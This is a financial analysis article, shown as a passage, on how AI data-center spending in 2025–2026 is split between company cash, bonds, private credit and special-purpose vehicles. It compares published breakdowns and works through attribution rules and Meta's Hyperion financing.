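Stefan Hepp, who teaches at Chicago Booth, set out to learn how much AI financing depends on the same underlying demand. *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026), the working paper behind the map, argues that long-term contracts and expected cash flows support much of this borrowing, rather than cash that companies have already earned. That question concerns lenders, so the map leaves out company cash and equity. It counts the debt still owed, as Chicago Booth reports:

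- about $520 billion of hyperscalers' bonds (49% of the sum)
- about $250 billion of project and data-center finance, usually tied to one facility and its tenants (23%)
- about $200 billion of private credit (19%)
- about $60 billion of infrastructure and asset-backed securities (6%)
- about $35 billion of chip-backed loans to specialist compute providers (3%)

Together these come to roughly $1.07 trillion. The bond figure is the easiest to verify, because companies report the bonds they owe. Hepp describes the private credit figure as a personal estimate, not an observed total. The estimate is close to the BIS count, which covers a different set of borrowers.

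Even a precise bond figure can overstate borrowing for AI. Patkar and colleagues show that Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet already had about $189 billion of bonds in the main US index in July 2025, and note that Oracle had earlier borrowed to buy another company and to return money to shareholders. Those older bonds help show who has lent to hyperscalers, but they did not necessarily pay for any chips.

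The categories can also overlap, because hyperscaler bonds are defined by the borrower, private credit by the lender, and chip-backed loans by the collateral. In June 2026 the asset managers Apollo and Blackstone created an SPV that raised $35 billion of debt, bought chips and leased them to Anthropic. An analyst could file that deal under private credit because of who arranged it, under asset-backed securities because lease payments repay it, or under chip-backed loans. The deal is as large as the whole chip-backed row, so filing it differently would change the breakdown substantially.

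Hepp also left out supplier support and leases that had not yet begun. S&P had identified about $675 billion of such leases signed by hyperscalers, which are commitments and not loans. Supplier support, such as Nvidia's promise to buy up to $6.3 billion of CoreWeave's unsold capacity, is growing, but Hepp found no reliable way to measure it.

### Bahure's split for 2026

Bahure (2026), in *Who is paying for AI?*, an essay from May, tried to divide a single year's spending. It puts the 2026 build-out at about $786 billion, with 60% from company cash, 22% from bonds and 18% from private credit and other borrowing off the companies' balance sheets. The calculation is short enough to reproduce:

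1. Take forecast capex of $646 billion for the five largest hyperscalers.
2. Add $140 billion for projects that other entities finance on their behalf, such as Meta's campus in Louisiana. This gives $786 billion.
3. Assume that the $175 billion of bonds in a Bank of America forecast all pays for capex.
4. Subtract the bonds from $646 billion, which leaves $471 billion of cash.

Bahure acknowledges that the shares are estimates but describes the capex total and the bond issuance as firm. Both were still forecasts in May 2026, with seven months of the year left, and the $786 billion includes Bahure's own off-balance-sheet figure of $140 billion. If that figure were $100 billion, the cash share would rise to 63%, and at $200 billion it would fall to 56%.

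The borrowing figure also seems to include debt from companies whose spending is not counted. Bahure classifies about $25 billion of the year's borrowing as high-yield, which means the borrowers have a higher risk of default. All five hyperscalers had investment-grade ratings, which signal a lower risk, so this debt probably belongs to smaller companies. Removing it would raise the cash share to about 63%.

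The attribution rule has a much larger effect. Bahure expected the five companies' capex to roughly equal their operating cash flow in 2026, so an analyst who counted that cash first would conclude that it paid for almost all of the $646 billion, or 82% of the larger total.

The essay also reports that 53% of the wider sector's outside money is private credit and 13% is investment-grade bonds. These percentages are Morgan Stanley's $800 billion and $200 billion divided by the $1.5 trillion gap, so they don't independently confirm Morgan Stanley's estimate.

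### JPMorgan's forecasts and other later estimates

JPMorgan comes closest to a second full forecast. Its strategists expected about $5 trillion of spending over five years, according to InvestmentNews' *AI’s $5T data-center boom will dip into every debt market, JPMorgan says* (2025). They assigned $1.5 trillion to investment-grade bonds, about $150 billion to bonds and loans of riskier companies, and up to $40 billion a year to securitizations. That left a gap of $1.4 trillion, which private credit and governments could help fill.

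These pieces add up to $3.25 trillion, so about $1.75 trillion, or 35%, would have to come from company cash. But *AI Infrastructure Demands $650 Billion in Annual Revenue for Viable Returns*, another account of the analysis, reports that hyperscalers were reinvesting around $500 billion a year, which would be $2.5 trillion over five years. With that much company cash, the pieces would exceed the total by about $750 billion. This may be partly because some of the $500 billion goes to warehouses and other things besides data centers, or comes from bonds that JPMorgan counted separately.

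*What bubble?* (Estrada, 2026) reports that by June 2026 JPMorgan had raised its estimate of total spending through 2030 to $5.5 trillion and its estimate of debt to $4.1 trillion. Debt would be about 75% of spending, almost twice the share in the Morgan Stanley split. JPMorgan expected more than $2.1 trillion of this debt to be investment-grade bonds. The bank said it had raised its debt estimate partly because loans now covered over 85% of a project's cost on average, and more than 90% in some cases.

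The 75% looks too high for a share of funding. It leaves $1.4 trillion for cash and equity over the whole period, yet JPMorgan expected the hyperscalers' operating cash flow to pass $900 billion in 2027 alone. The bank says companies are choosing to borrow while terms are good and can repay the debt later. Refinancing may also inflate the figure. In *Can credit markets absorb the AI buildout?*, from the bank's asset management arm, Jackson and Liu (2026) expect many projects to start with bank loans or high-yield debt and move to investment-grade bonds when they are finished. Adding up all the debt issued along the way would count the funding for the same project twice.

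JPMorgan also has a business interest here. The month it published the higher forecast, it led a $4.25 billion bond sale that covered 95% of the cost of a Texas data center, a record for bonds of this kind. The bank's analysts can see such deals firsthand, but deals that reach the bond market may involve more debt than the average project.

The most reliable numbers in these later papers are for bonds already sold. Jackson and Liu count $17 billion of bonds sold by hyperscalers in 2024, $109 billion in 2025 and $194 billion in the first half of 2026. They note that the usual US corporate bond index leaves out bonds sold only to large institutions, and that data-center projects increasingly use these bonds, so a count based on that index will be too low.

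Morgan Stanley has also updated its forecasts for individual funding channels. Reuters' *Global AI debt issuance to top $500 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the bank expected nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt worldwide in 2026, of which borrowers had issued about $236 billion by the end of May. Cambridge Associates' *Should Credit Investors Be Concerned About Rising AI-Related Debt Issuance?* reports that the bank forecast $400 billion of bonds from hyperscalers and related companies in 2026. That is twice what the 2025 split had projected for the large technology companies over four years.

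No full breakdown from Goldman Sachs, Moody's or a central bank has become as widely used. Cleary Gottlieb quotes Goldman's $5.3 trillion total without dividing it among funders. Central banks have mostly counted borrowing and commitments, which cannot show the share that companies fund with their own cash.

### Which breakdowns can be compared

Each percentage in this table is a share of that author's own total. For JPMorgan's two forecasts, the remaining share is calculated from the published pieces.

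| Breakdown | Period and scope | Result | Method | What was observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, July 2025 (Patkar and colleagues) | 2025–28, all data centers worldwide | Cash 48%, bonds 7%, securitized 5%, private credit 28%, other 12% | Subtraction, then a 70/30 division | Past debt sales and a few deals' loan ratios |
| JPMorgan, November 2025 (InvestmentNews) | Five years, AI and data centers | Investment-grade bonds 30%, riskier debt 3%, securitized up to 4%, private credit and governments 28%, left over 35% | Forecast for each debt market, then a gap | Recent cash flow and capex |
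| JPMorgan, June 2026 (Estrada) | Through 2030, AI worldwide | Debt 75%, including investment-grade bonds 38%; left over 25% | Forecast, raised because of higher loan ratios | Loan ratios on recent deals |
| Hepp, 2026 (Chicago Booth) | Debt owed in 2026, AI infrastructure | Bonds 49%, project finance 23%, private credit 19%, asset-backed 6%, chip-backed 3% | Adding up types of debt | Mainly bonds; private credit is an estimate |
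| Bahure, May 2026 | 2026, five hyperscalers and projects financed for them | Cash 60%, bonds 22%, off-balance-sheet 18% | Capex minus bonds, plus an estimate | No full-year figure |

The cash shares of 48% and 60% are not directly comparable, because Morgan Stanley's 48% is a share of spending on all the world's data centers and Bahure's 60% is a share of spending by and for five companies. Both subtract bonds from hyperscaler capex, though, so that step can be compared. Cash covers 88% of the hyperscalers' own capex in the Morgan Stanley split ($1.4 trillion of $1.6 trillion) and a lower share, 73%, in Bahure's ($471 billion of $646 billion). The years still differ, and Bahure's split for 2026 alone should show more borrowing than Morgan Stanley's four-year forecast, which begins in 2025.

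Hepp's percentages can be compared only with the debt in the other breakdowns, and only imperfectly, because they mix old borrowing with new. Bonds make up 49% of Hepp's total, 56% of the borrowing in Bahure's split and 51% of the debt in JPMorgan's June forecast, but only 17% in Morgan Stanley's. Morgan Stanley's share is lower partly because Patkar and colleagues counted mainly dollar bonds from the largest technology companies. The other three breakdowns are not fully independent, because all appeared after hyperscalers had begun selling bonds on a large scale.

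The two breakdowns of debt are much more similar when bonds are excluded. Private credit accounts for 84% of the remaining debt in Morgan Stanley's breakdown, while private credit, project finance and chip-backed loans together account for 89% in Hepp's. The main disagreement is therefore about bonds, and Morgan Stanley's bond figure is probably too low. Under Morgan Stanley's arithmetic, a higher bond figure would reduce the 48% share for cash and leave the $800 billion for private credit unchanged.

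## Splitting large companies' spending between cash, bonds and shares

Patkar et al. and Bahure both estimated the hyperscalers' cash contribution by subtracting bonds from capex. A company's cash-flow statement, which lists the money it received and paid out over a period, is a better starting point because it also shows share sales and other uses of that cash, such as dividends. The statement alone doesn't determine how to split the spending between cash, bonds and shares, so the analyst also needs an attribution rule.

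### Reading a cash-flow statement

A cash flow statement has three parts. The operating part shows the cash the business generated. The investing part includes purchases of property and equipment, which are capex in cash terms. The financing part covers money from lenders and shareholders, and money returned to them through debt repayments, dividends and buybacks (a company's purchases of its own shares). The three parts add up to the change in the company's cash balance. Leased data centers mostly don't appear in the capex line.

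Profit is a poor substitute for operating cash flow because it includes gains and losses that involve no cash. A company can't buy servers with a gain on its investments unless it sells them. Alphabet's profit for the third quarter of 2026 included an $8.7 billion loss on shares it owns in other companies, according to Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). Amazon's profit fell in the same quarter mainly because a year earlier it had recorded $9.5 billion of gains on its investments in Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026).

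To prepare a split, an analyst can take these steps:

1. Take operating cash flow for the period.
2. Add net borrowing, which is new debt minus repayments of old debt.
3. Add the money from selling new shares.
4. List the uses: capex, dividends, buybacks, acquisitions and any increase in the cash balance.
5. Check that sources and uses match.

### Three rules for one invented company

Suppose a company generates 100 of operating cash, borrows 25 and sells 5 of new shares. It spends 110 on capex and pays 20 to shareholders through dividends and buybacks, so its inflows and outflows both total 130.

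All of this money is interchangeable. The company could put the 25 from its lenders in a separate account and pay for chips only from there, but it would then have 25 more of its own cash available for dividends and everything else. Neither its spending nor its debts would change. An attribution rule is therefore a choice by the analyst, and three rules are reasonable here:

- **Capex first:** operating cash pays for capex before anything else.
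- **Shareholders first:** operating cash pays for dividends and buybacks, and only the rest is available for capex.
- **Pro rata:** every use draws on every source in the same proportions.

In the table, debt and new shares are assumed to cover the rest of the capex in the same ratio as the company raised them, 25 to 5. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Rule | Operating cash that goes to capex | Cash | Debt | New shares |
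|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex first | 100 | 91% | 8% | 2% |
| Shareholders first | 100 − 20 = 80 | 73% | 23% | 5% |
| Pro rata | 110 × 100/130 = 85 | 77% | 19% | 4% |

The same accounts therefore support the statement that lenders paid for 8% of capex and the statement that they paid for 23%.

The split is different for the last dollar of capex. The company has already used all its operating cash, so to spend one dollar more it would have to borrow, sell shares or pay its shareholders less. If it keeps its payouts the same, the last dollar comes entirely from outside the company, even though operating cash paid for most of the capex. The average split describes who has funded AI computing so far, but estimating how tighter credit would affect the next data center requires looking at the last dollar.

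The capex-first rule makes a company look as independent of lenders as possible. The shareholders-first rule is realistic for dividends, which companies dislike cutting, but less so for buybacks, which they can stop quickly. If 5 of the 20 were dividends and 15 were buybacks, an analyst could prioritize only the dividends, which would make the cash share 86%. The pro rata rule is the most neutral because it requires no guess about the company's priorities, and it is the best default for describing past spending.

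Many published estimates subtract all outside money from capex and call the rest cash. For the invented company, this shortcut gives 110 − 25 − 5 = 80, or 73%, the same result as shareholders first. FactSet's ratio of added debt to capex and the cash figures from Patkar and colleagues and from Bahure all work this way. The two methods agree only when all the money not spent on capex goes to shareholders. But companies also buy other businesses or leave borrowed money in the bank. The shortcut treats all of that money as if it had paid for capex, so it can make the cash share far too low.

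### The rules applied to five companies

The next table uses the most recent figures for each company. Alphabet's come from Rijo and Amazon's from Newsroom America. Microsoft's and Meta's are those given earlier, from Microsoft's June results and from Platformonomics. Oracle's come from a newsletter, *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026), which does not say what period they cover, though it is probably the quarter to August 2026. Amazon's capex is what it paid minus incentives and proceeds from property sales.

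| $ billion | Period | Operating cash | Capex | Capex first | Shareholders first | Pro rata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Quarter to Sept. 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | 82% | 82% before dividends | 51% |
| Amazon | Year to Sept. 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | 80% | 80% or less | 80% or less |
| Meta | Calendar 2025 | 115.8 | 72.2 | 100% | 100% if payouts were under 43.6 | 79% or less |
| Microsoft | Quarter to June 2026 | 55.4 | 35.8 | 100% | 100% if payouts were under 19.6 | 100% or less |
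| Oracle | Probably quarter to Aug. 2026 | 23.1 | 28.5 | 81% | 81% or less | 81% or less |

Some entries are limits because the result also depends on payouts or on how much outside money the company raised. The three rules should give nearly the same result for Amazon if it raised only what it needed, because it has traditionally paid no dividend and rarely bought back shares. Meta's row predates the third quarter of 2026, when its free cash flow turned negative, so its cash share is probably lower now.

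The methods give very different results for Alphabet. It raised $28.7 billion from new notes, a type of bond, and $12.4 billion from new shares in the quarter, although its capex exceeded its operating cash by $9.1 billion. Capex first gives a cash share of 82% and pro rata gives 51%. The subtraction shortcut gives 20%, because it assigns all $41.1 billion of outside money to capex. That last figure is hard to defend because Alphabet raised $32 billion more than the shortfall, so some of the money must have gone to other uses or stayed in the bank. Some of it may pay for equipment in the next quarter, when Alphabet needs to spend another $63–73 billion to meet its 2026 plan.

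The same problem arises with Meta in 2025. It sold $30 billion of bonds that October, according to IESE Insight, a business school publication, even though its operating cash exceeded its capex for the year by $43.6 billion. Under the capex-first method, Meta funded all of its capex itself that year. The pro rata method puts the self-funded share at 79% counting only that bond sale, and any other borrowing would lower it. Subtracting the $30 billion from capex gives a share of 58%.

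The length of the period can matter as much as the rule. In the year to September 2026, Alphabet's capex was $159.8 billion and its free cash flow was $19.7 billion, which implies $179.5 billion of operating cash. The capex-first rule therefore gives a cash share of 100% for the year, but 82% for the last quarter. For Amazon's last quarter, Moltzen reports $42.4 billion of operating cash and $77.3 billion of capex, which would lower its cash share from 80% for the year to 55%. However, $42.4 billion also equals Amazon's negative free cash flow for the whole year. The match may be a coincidence or an error, so the annual figures are safer. They also smooth out the holiday season, when a retailer's cash flow is unusual.

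An analyst should apply the rule to each company before adding up the results. By Fitzgerald's count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had a combined free cash flow of $62 billion in the year to September 2026, so cash covered all their capex when their accounts are combined. But Amazon fell short by $42.4 billion. Subtracting the figures for Amazon and Alphabet from the total leaves about $85 billion for Meta and Microsoft together, and that money did not pay for Amazon's servers.

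### What can distort operating cash

Operating cash flow is observed, but it can change for reasons that have little to do with how well a business is doing. Alphabet's operating profit rose 30% in the third quarter of 2026, while its operating cash flow fell 13%. Rijo traces much of the difference to working capital, the money tied up in unpaid customer bills, inventory and similar items. Changes in working capital used $17.4 billion of cash in the quarter, after adding $3.8 billion a year earlier. Without this year's changes, Alphabet would have had $59.7 billion of operating cash flow, more than enough to cover its capex.

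Part of that money may have gone into AI computing. Alphabet put $11 billion of cash into inventory in the first nine months of 2026, and it had begun selling complete systems built around its TPU chips. The company doesn't explain the increase, but if the inventory is mostly AI systems awaiting sale, Alphabet is funding AI hardware that never appears in its capex. An estimate based only on capex would leave out this hardware until a customer bought it.

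Alphabet gave employees $8.6 billion of stock-based compensation in the quarter. The cash-flow statement adds this back to profit because no cash left the company, but existing shareholders bear the cost by owning a smaller part of it. If an analyst counts the $8.6 billion as shareholders' money, Alphabet's cash share falls from 82% to 66% under the capex-first method. Few published estimates make this adjustment, and omitting it is reasonable as long as the analyst treats every company the same way.

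Money from customers can also look like a company's own cash, because companies normally count prepayments as operating cash. In one quarter, Oracle received $4.6 billion in customer prepayments to help pay for capex, according to 董's account of a Morgan Stanley report. Morgan Stanley regards such prepayments as closer to debt, because Oracle receives the money more than a year before it records the revenue and has to recognize interest on it. If the $23.1 billion of operating cash in the table includes a prepayment of that size, Oracle's own cash covered 65% of its capex rather than 81%.

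### The turn to outside money in 2026

Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion in the year to September 2025 to minus $42.4 billion in the year to September 2026. Its operating cash flow rose 29%, but its purchases of property and equipment rose much faster, by $94.8 billion after incentives and sales of property. Alphabet's free cash flow was negative in both the second and third quarters of 2026.

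A November 2026 paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis examined ten large US technology companies from 2018 to early 2026. It found that data-center builders' investment had nearly reached their operating cash flow and that they were relying more on debt, while chip makers were still paying for their expansion themselves (EconoTimes, *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says*, 2026). Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five hyperscalers' capex to exceed $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, their combined operating cash flow.

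Morgan Stanley expects the gap to widen in 2027, with more than $1.2 trillion of cash capex against about $1 trillion of operating cash, according to 董. Even if operating cash went to capex first, it could cover at most about 83% of that capex. The share would be lower if some companies had cash left over, because their surplus would not fund the others' capex.

Alphabet has also freed cash without new borrowing by stopping its share buybacks, which had been running at more than $60 billion a year. At the invented company, cutting payouts from 20 to zero would reduce the borrowing it needs from 25 to 5. All three rules would then give a cash share of 91%, because the company would pay nothing to shareholders. Pausing buybacks therefore makes estimates depend less on the choice of rule, provided the company doesn't raise more money than it needs.

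It also complicates the view that the last dollar of capex comes from lenders. If a company still buys back shares, that dollar can come from money that shareholders would otherwise have received. Once buybacks reach zero, the company has to use savings, cut the dividend, borrow, sell shares or spend less.

### Share sales by Alphabet, Meta and Oracle

Alphabet planned to sell $84.75 billion of shares but had not received all of that money by September 2026. According to FactSet, the $44.75 billion part for general purposes includes $10 billion of shares sold privately to Berkshire Hathaway, and the $40 billion part for employees' taxes is to be raised by selling shares gradually on the stock exchange. 董 reports share sales of $50 billion in the second quarter, and Rijo reports $12.4 billion in the third.

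The third-quarter money probably came from the gradual program, because the $50 billion in the second quarter already exceeds the $44.75 billion in the other part. If the stated purpose is taken literally, most of the $12.4 billion went to tax authorities, not chip suppliers. But Alphabet would otherwise have had to pay those taxes with other money, so selling the shares leaves more of its own cash for chips, as FactSet also points out. The stated purpose of a share sale is therefore useful, but an attribution rule is still needed.

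Meta also launched a $35 billion share sale in the fall and planned a further $60 billion program, according to *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026) from Second Order, a site that tracks the AI industry. The $35 billion is about a quarter of the $135–145 billion that Meta planned to spend on capex in 2026. An estimate for 2026 should leave out the $60 billion until Meta sells those shares.

Oracle relied on outside money earlier and more heavily for its size. In the financial year to May 2026 it raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity, and it planned to raise roughly $40 billion more in the following year. FactSet reported in July that Oracle did not expect to issue more debt in calendar 2026. By early November it had sold new bonds, including some due in 2046 that pay 8.65% interest. A company that depends on outside money can change its plans within months, so an analyst should not count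 planned funding as completed.

### How many bonds

The hyperscalers issued $120 billion of bonds in 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, according to Chicago Booth. Three sales made up $73 billion of that: $18 billion by Oracle in September, $30 billion by Meta in October and $25 billion by Alphabet in November. IESE Insight reports that investors placed $125 billion of orders for Meta's bonds, more than four times the amount on offer. Because so much of the money arrived late in the year, it could not have paid for most of the equipment the companies had already bought. Some of it probably funded spending in 2026.

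The total for 2026 is much larger, but it depends on which borrowers and types of debt an analyst includes. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) collects several estimates, and dwealth.news' *The AI Investment Story Moves from Equity to Debt* gives one from Goldman Sachs.

| Amount for 2026 | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $228–296 billion | Bonds of the five hyperscalers | EconoTimes |
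| About $368 billion | AI-related investment-grade bonds | EconoTimes |
| Nearly $500 billion | AI-related debt that Goldman Sachs was tracking in August | dwealth.news |
| $599 billion | AI-related debt | EconoTimes |
| Over $680 billion, by October | The Federal Reserve's count of debt for advanced computing | Lichtenberg |

The Federal Reserve's count includes public bond sales and bonds sold under Rule 144A, a US rule that lets companies sell to large institutions without registering the bonds for public sale. It leaves out other private placements, made under Section 4(a)(2) of US securities law, so it misses some borrowing from private lenders. The outlet reporting these details is not a strong source, but the Federal Reserve also warned that private deals make the total hard to measure.

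This count already needs updating because the Federal Reserve used data only up to October 28. According to Moltzen, Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet borrowed another $50 billion and €15 billion over the eight days from October 29.

The Federal Reserve also estimates that more than $1.1 trillion of public debt tied to advanced computing was outstanding in October. This is the total owed at that point, not the amount borrowed over a period, so an analyst should not add it to the $680 billion. If the two figures cover the same kinds of debt, more than half of the outstanding debt could have been issued in 2026.

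### Why one share is 31% and another 19%

The Federal Reserve's 31% and the 19% that 董 reports from Morgan Stanley appear to be shares of the same market, the investment-grade debt that non-financial companies issued in 2026. They differ mainly in which borrowers they include. Morgan Stanley counted only hyperscalers' bonds, while the Federal Reserve counted borrowing for advanced computing, which also includes other investment-grade companies such as chip makers. The dates also differ slightly, as Morgan Stanley's figure is from around the beginning of September.

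The dollar estimates provide a rough check on the two shares. If $368 billion of AI-related investment-grade bonds is 31% of the market, the whole market is about $1.19 trillion. If the hyperscalers' $228 billion is 19%, it is $1.2 trillion. The two shares are therefore compatible, with hyperscalers accounting for a little over 60% of the AI-related bonds. But this depends on using the lowest estimate for the hyperscalers, since $296 billion would imply a market of almost $1.56 trillion. EconoTimes also doesn't name the firms behind the estimates, so the match is encouraging but not conclusive.

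Dividing the $680 billion by an investment-grade market of $1.2 trillion would give 57%, so the 31% must come from a different calculation. The $680 billion also includes debt from riskier borrowers and other debt outside the investment-grade corporate market, although investment-grade technology companies issued most of it, according to 樊.

Morgan Stanley's comparison with 2025 looks wrong. 董 reports that the hyperscalers' share of investment-grade bonds issued by non-financial companies rose from 2% in 2025 to 19% in 2026. The hyperscalers sold $120 billion of bonds in 2025. If that was 2% of the market, the total would have been $6 trillion, about five times the $1.2 trillion implied for 2026. If the 2025 market was also $1.2 trillion, their share would have been about 10%. Perhaps the 2% covers only the early part of 2025, before the largest sales. The hyperscalers' share probably about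 doubled, which is still a sharp rise.

These percentages describe new bonds in a single year. AI-related debt was a smaller share of all outstanding US investment-grade bonds, about 15% by an estimate that IESE reports. Such figures matter mainly to bond investors who want to avoid depending too heavily on one industry.

### New money and refinancing

A company that sells a bond to repay an old one has raised no new money for data centers. The invented company's 25 of net borrowing might be 35 of new bonds minus 10 of repayments. An analyst who mistakenly used the 35 in the subtraction shortcut would put the debt share at 32% instead of 23%.

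This error is still small for the hyperscalers, because they had little debt until recently and few of their old bonds are coming due. Moltzen lists $9.5 billion of bonds that Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon must repay in the first half of 2027, and another $5.75 billion due from Alphabet, Oracle and Amazon later that year. The list may be incomplete, but its total of about $15 billion is less than a third of what four of the companies borrowed in eight days. Most of their new bonds therefore bring in new money.

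Refinancing is probably more common among smaller borrowers, who often replace construction loans. The best way to exclude it from the total is to compare the debt outstanding at the start and end of the year. For example, if advanced-computing debt started the year at a hypothetical $600 billion and ended it at $1.1 trillion, while borrowers issued $680 billion, then $500 billion was new money and $180 billion replaced repaid debt. Without a real starting figure, the $680 billion is best read as an upper limit on new money from the kinds of debt it covers.

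FactSet's 32% avoids this problem because it uses the increase in total debt. However, FactSet published it on July 23, before Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had all reported June-quarter results, so the figure probably leaves out much of the borrowing in 2026. Hyperscalers sold more bonds in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, so an updated ratio would probably be higher.

Borrowing also affects later estimates of company cash, because interest payments reduce operating cash flow. At 7%, every $100 billion of debt costs $7 billion a year. The hyperscalers' bonds due in 2027 carry rates between 0.8% and 4.55%. Meta is paying 7.35% on new bonds due in 2046, and Microsoft is paying 6.15% on its recent notes. Refinancing the older bonds at the newer rates adds no money for data centers and reduces the companies' own cash.

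### Which part of the borrowing pays for AI

Large companies usually borrow for the whole business, so an analyst needs another assumption to separate AI from other uses. The simplest is that AI's share of capex is also its share of every source of money. In 2025, Amazon's cloud division accounted for about 72% of the company's capex. If the same share held in the year to September 2026, about $30 billion of Amazon's $42.4 billion shortfall would come from the cloud division and $12 billion from warehouses and other uses.

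That probably understates the role of AI in creating the shortfall. Amazon said that the $94.8 billion increase in its purchases mainly reflected investment in AI. Without the increase, it would have had about $52 billion in free cash flow and no gap to fill, so all of the outside money can be traced to the growth in AI spending. The $30 billion is the better figure for a breakdown of total funding, because it treats AI and warehouses equally, but the full $42.4 billion is better for explaining why Amazon needs outside money.

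The 72% is an upper limit on the AI share because it includes ordinary web hosting. Amazon's $220 billion plan for 2026 also covers robots and satellites as well as chips, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026).

Company debt totals have the same weakness, since they include older borrowing for other purposes. The Federal Reserve's report tracks the debt of seven companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that their combined debt had passed $800 billion by June, but Lichtenberg quotes the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr as saying in November that it "is expected to exceed $800 billion before year's end". Barr's statement is the more direct evidence.

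## Counting leases, project companies and private credit

Sung Cho of Goldman Sachs estimated in December 2025 that companies had paid for 90% of AI capex so far with operating cash and 10% with corporate debt, according to World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?*. Two months earlier, investors had lent about $27 billion for a data center that Meta will use. That money probably isn't included in either share, because Meta was not the borrower. An estimate based only on the hyperscalers' own accounts misses projects like this. Adding them risks double counting, because one data center can appear in the tenant's lease commitments, the project company's debt and the portfolio of the fund that bought the debt.

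### Meta's Louisiana campus

Meta (2025) put the cost of the campus, called Hyperion, at about $27 billion. This covers the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, but not the chips. Funds managed by Blue Owl, an investment firm, own 80% of the joint venture that will own the campus, and Meta owns 20%. Each side agreed to pay in proportion to its stake, which comes to about $21.6 billion for Blue Owl's funds and $5.4 billion for Meta.

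Most of Blue Owl's money came from a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) called Beignet Investor. It issued $27.3 billion of debt, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*. World Finance puts Beignet's equity at $3 billion, while PE Insights' *Pimco books $2bn gain on $27bn Meta data centre debt* puts it at $2.5 billion. Beignet probably borrowed only to pay for the 80% stake, since Meta's announcement describes the debt as part of the capital that Blue Owl would raise, but some accounts treat Beignet as the joint venture itself.

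The lenders are mainly bond investors. Funds run by PIMCO, a large bond manager, bought the most, according to Greenberg Traurig (2025), the law firm that represented them. PE Insights puts the funds' initial holding at roughly $18 billion. BlackRock bought more than $3 billion, according to Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new investment* (2025). That leaves about $6 billion for other investors.

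Beignet therefore raised about $30 billion to pay for $21.6 billion of construction. Interest probably explains most of the difference. The $27.3 billion of debt carries a rate of 6.58%, according to findvalue23 in the investment blog *Study*, so it costs about $1.8 billion a year. Meta's leases begin in 2029. If Beignet borrowed everything at the start, it would need around $6 billion for interest before then. Fees and reserves could account for the rest. An analyst who counts all the debt as construction funding would conclude that lenders paid for 101% of the campus.

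The deal also moved some spending from one funder to another. Meta had already started building and gave the venture land and unfinished construction. Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion of cash at the start, and the venture paid about $3 billion to Meta. That payment seems to have reimbursed Meta for work beyond its 20% share. If so, the $3 billion is in both Meta's earlier capex and the venture's $27 billion, and adding the two figures counts it twice.

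### What happens if Meta leaves

Meta's first leases last only four years, with options to extend them to a total of 20. Rent for those four years totals $12.31 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year. If Beignet repays its debt in equal installments over 20 years, it will still owe about $24 billion when the first leases end. Lenders would be very unlikely to accept that risk if the rent were their only assurance of repayment.

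Meta therefore gave a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta ends a lease or does not renew it, and certain other conditions are met, it must pay the difference between a guaranteed value and what the campus is then worth. The guaranteed value starts at about $28 billion and declines over time. If it had fallen to $24 billion when Meta left, and the campus were worth $15 billion, Meta would pay $9 billion. If each renewal also lasts four years, the guarantee covers every date before year 20 on which Meta could leave.

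Clifford Chance (2026), a law firm that advised on the financing, groups Hyperion with deals in which the tenant's lease runs until the bonds mature and the bonds' rating follows the tenant's. Meta can end its lease much earlier, but the guarantee makes doing so expensive enough that lenders are in a similar position. S&P rated the debt A+, one step below Meta. According to findvalue23, Meta must also pay for cost overruns beyond 105% of the budget, and must pay full rent even if construction is late, in exchange for later credits.

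If all of this support failed, Blue Owl and Meta would lose their equity first and the bondholders would lose next. Meta has guaranteed Hyperion's residual value up to a cap for 16 years. Capacity's *Meta's $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing* describes Meta's approach as leaving the residual value risk with a private partner, which is therefore mostly wrong for Hyperion.

Even so, the debt is not on Meta's balance sheet, and Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it considers a payment unlikely. S&P agrees that Meta should not count the debt as its own. According to IFR, a financial news service, S&P told investors that a site this important to a tenant "is normally a reason to consolidate", but that the deal leaves Meta enough freedom to go elsewhere. S&P values the guarantee at zero when it assesses Meta's own debt, yet The Information, a technology news site,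 lists the same guarantee among the things that lowered the risk of Beignet's bonds. S&P can defend both positions, because a payment that Meta is unlikely to make still protects lenders if it falls due. But an analyst who uses S&P's figures for Meta's debt will leave out Hyperion entirely. Beignet had hired S&P to assess the structure, which is normal for a bond rating but is a reason to check how other agencies treat it.

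Keeping the debt in Beignet costs Meta extra, which it will pay through the rent. findvalue23 compares Beignet's 6.58% with 5.44% on Meta's own bonds due in 2053, and estimates the extra cost at about $6.5 billion over 24 years. That assumes the full $27 billion stays outstanding until the end, so the true cost is lower if Beignet repays gradually.

Meta used a similar vehicle, with $12 billion of bonds, for a later campus in El Paso, Texas. Fitzgerald's figure of $41 billion for the two projects implies that the Texas one costs $14 billion. Outside investors' 80% share would be $11.2 billion, so the debt again exceeds the share of construction costs it has to cover.

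### Chips for Anthropic

Apollo and Blackstone's $35 billion vehicle for Anthropic owns chips instead of buildings. Broadcom makes the chips, and Apollo's financing arm owns the vehicle, according to Hepp's article for Chicago Booth.

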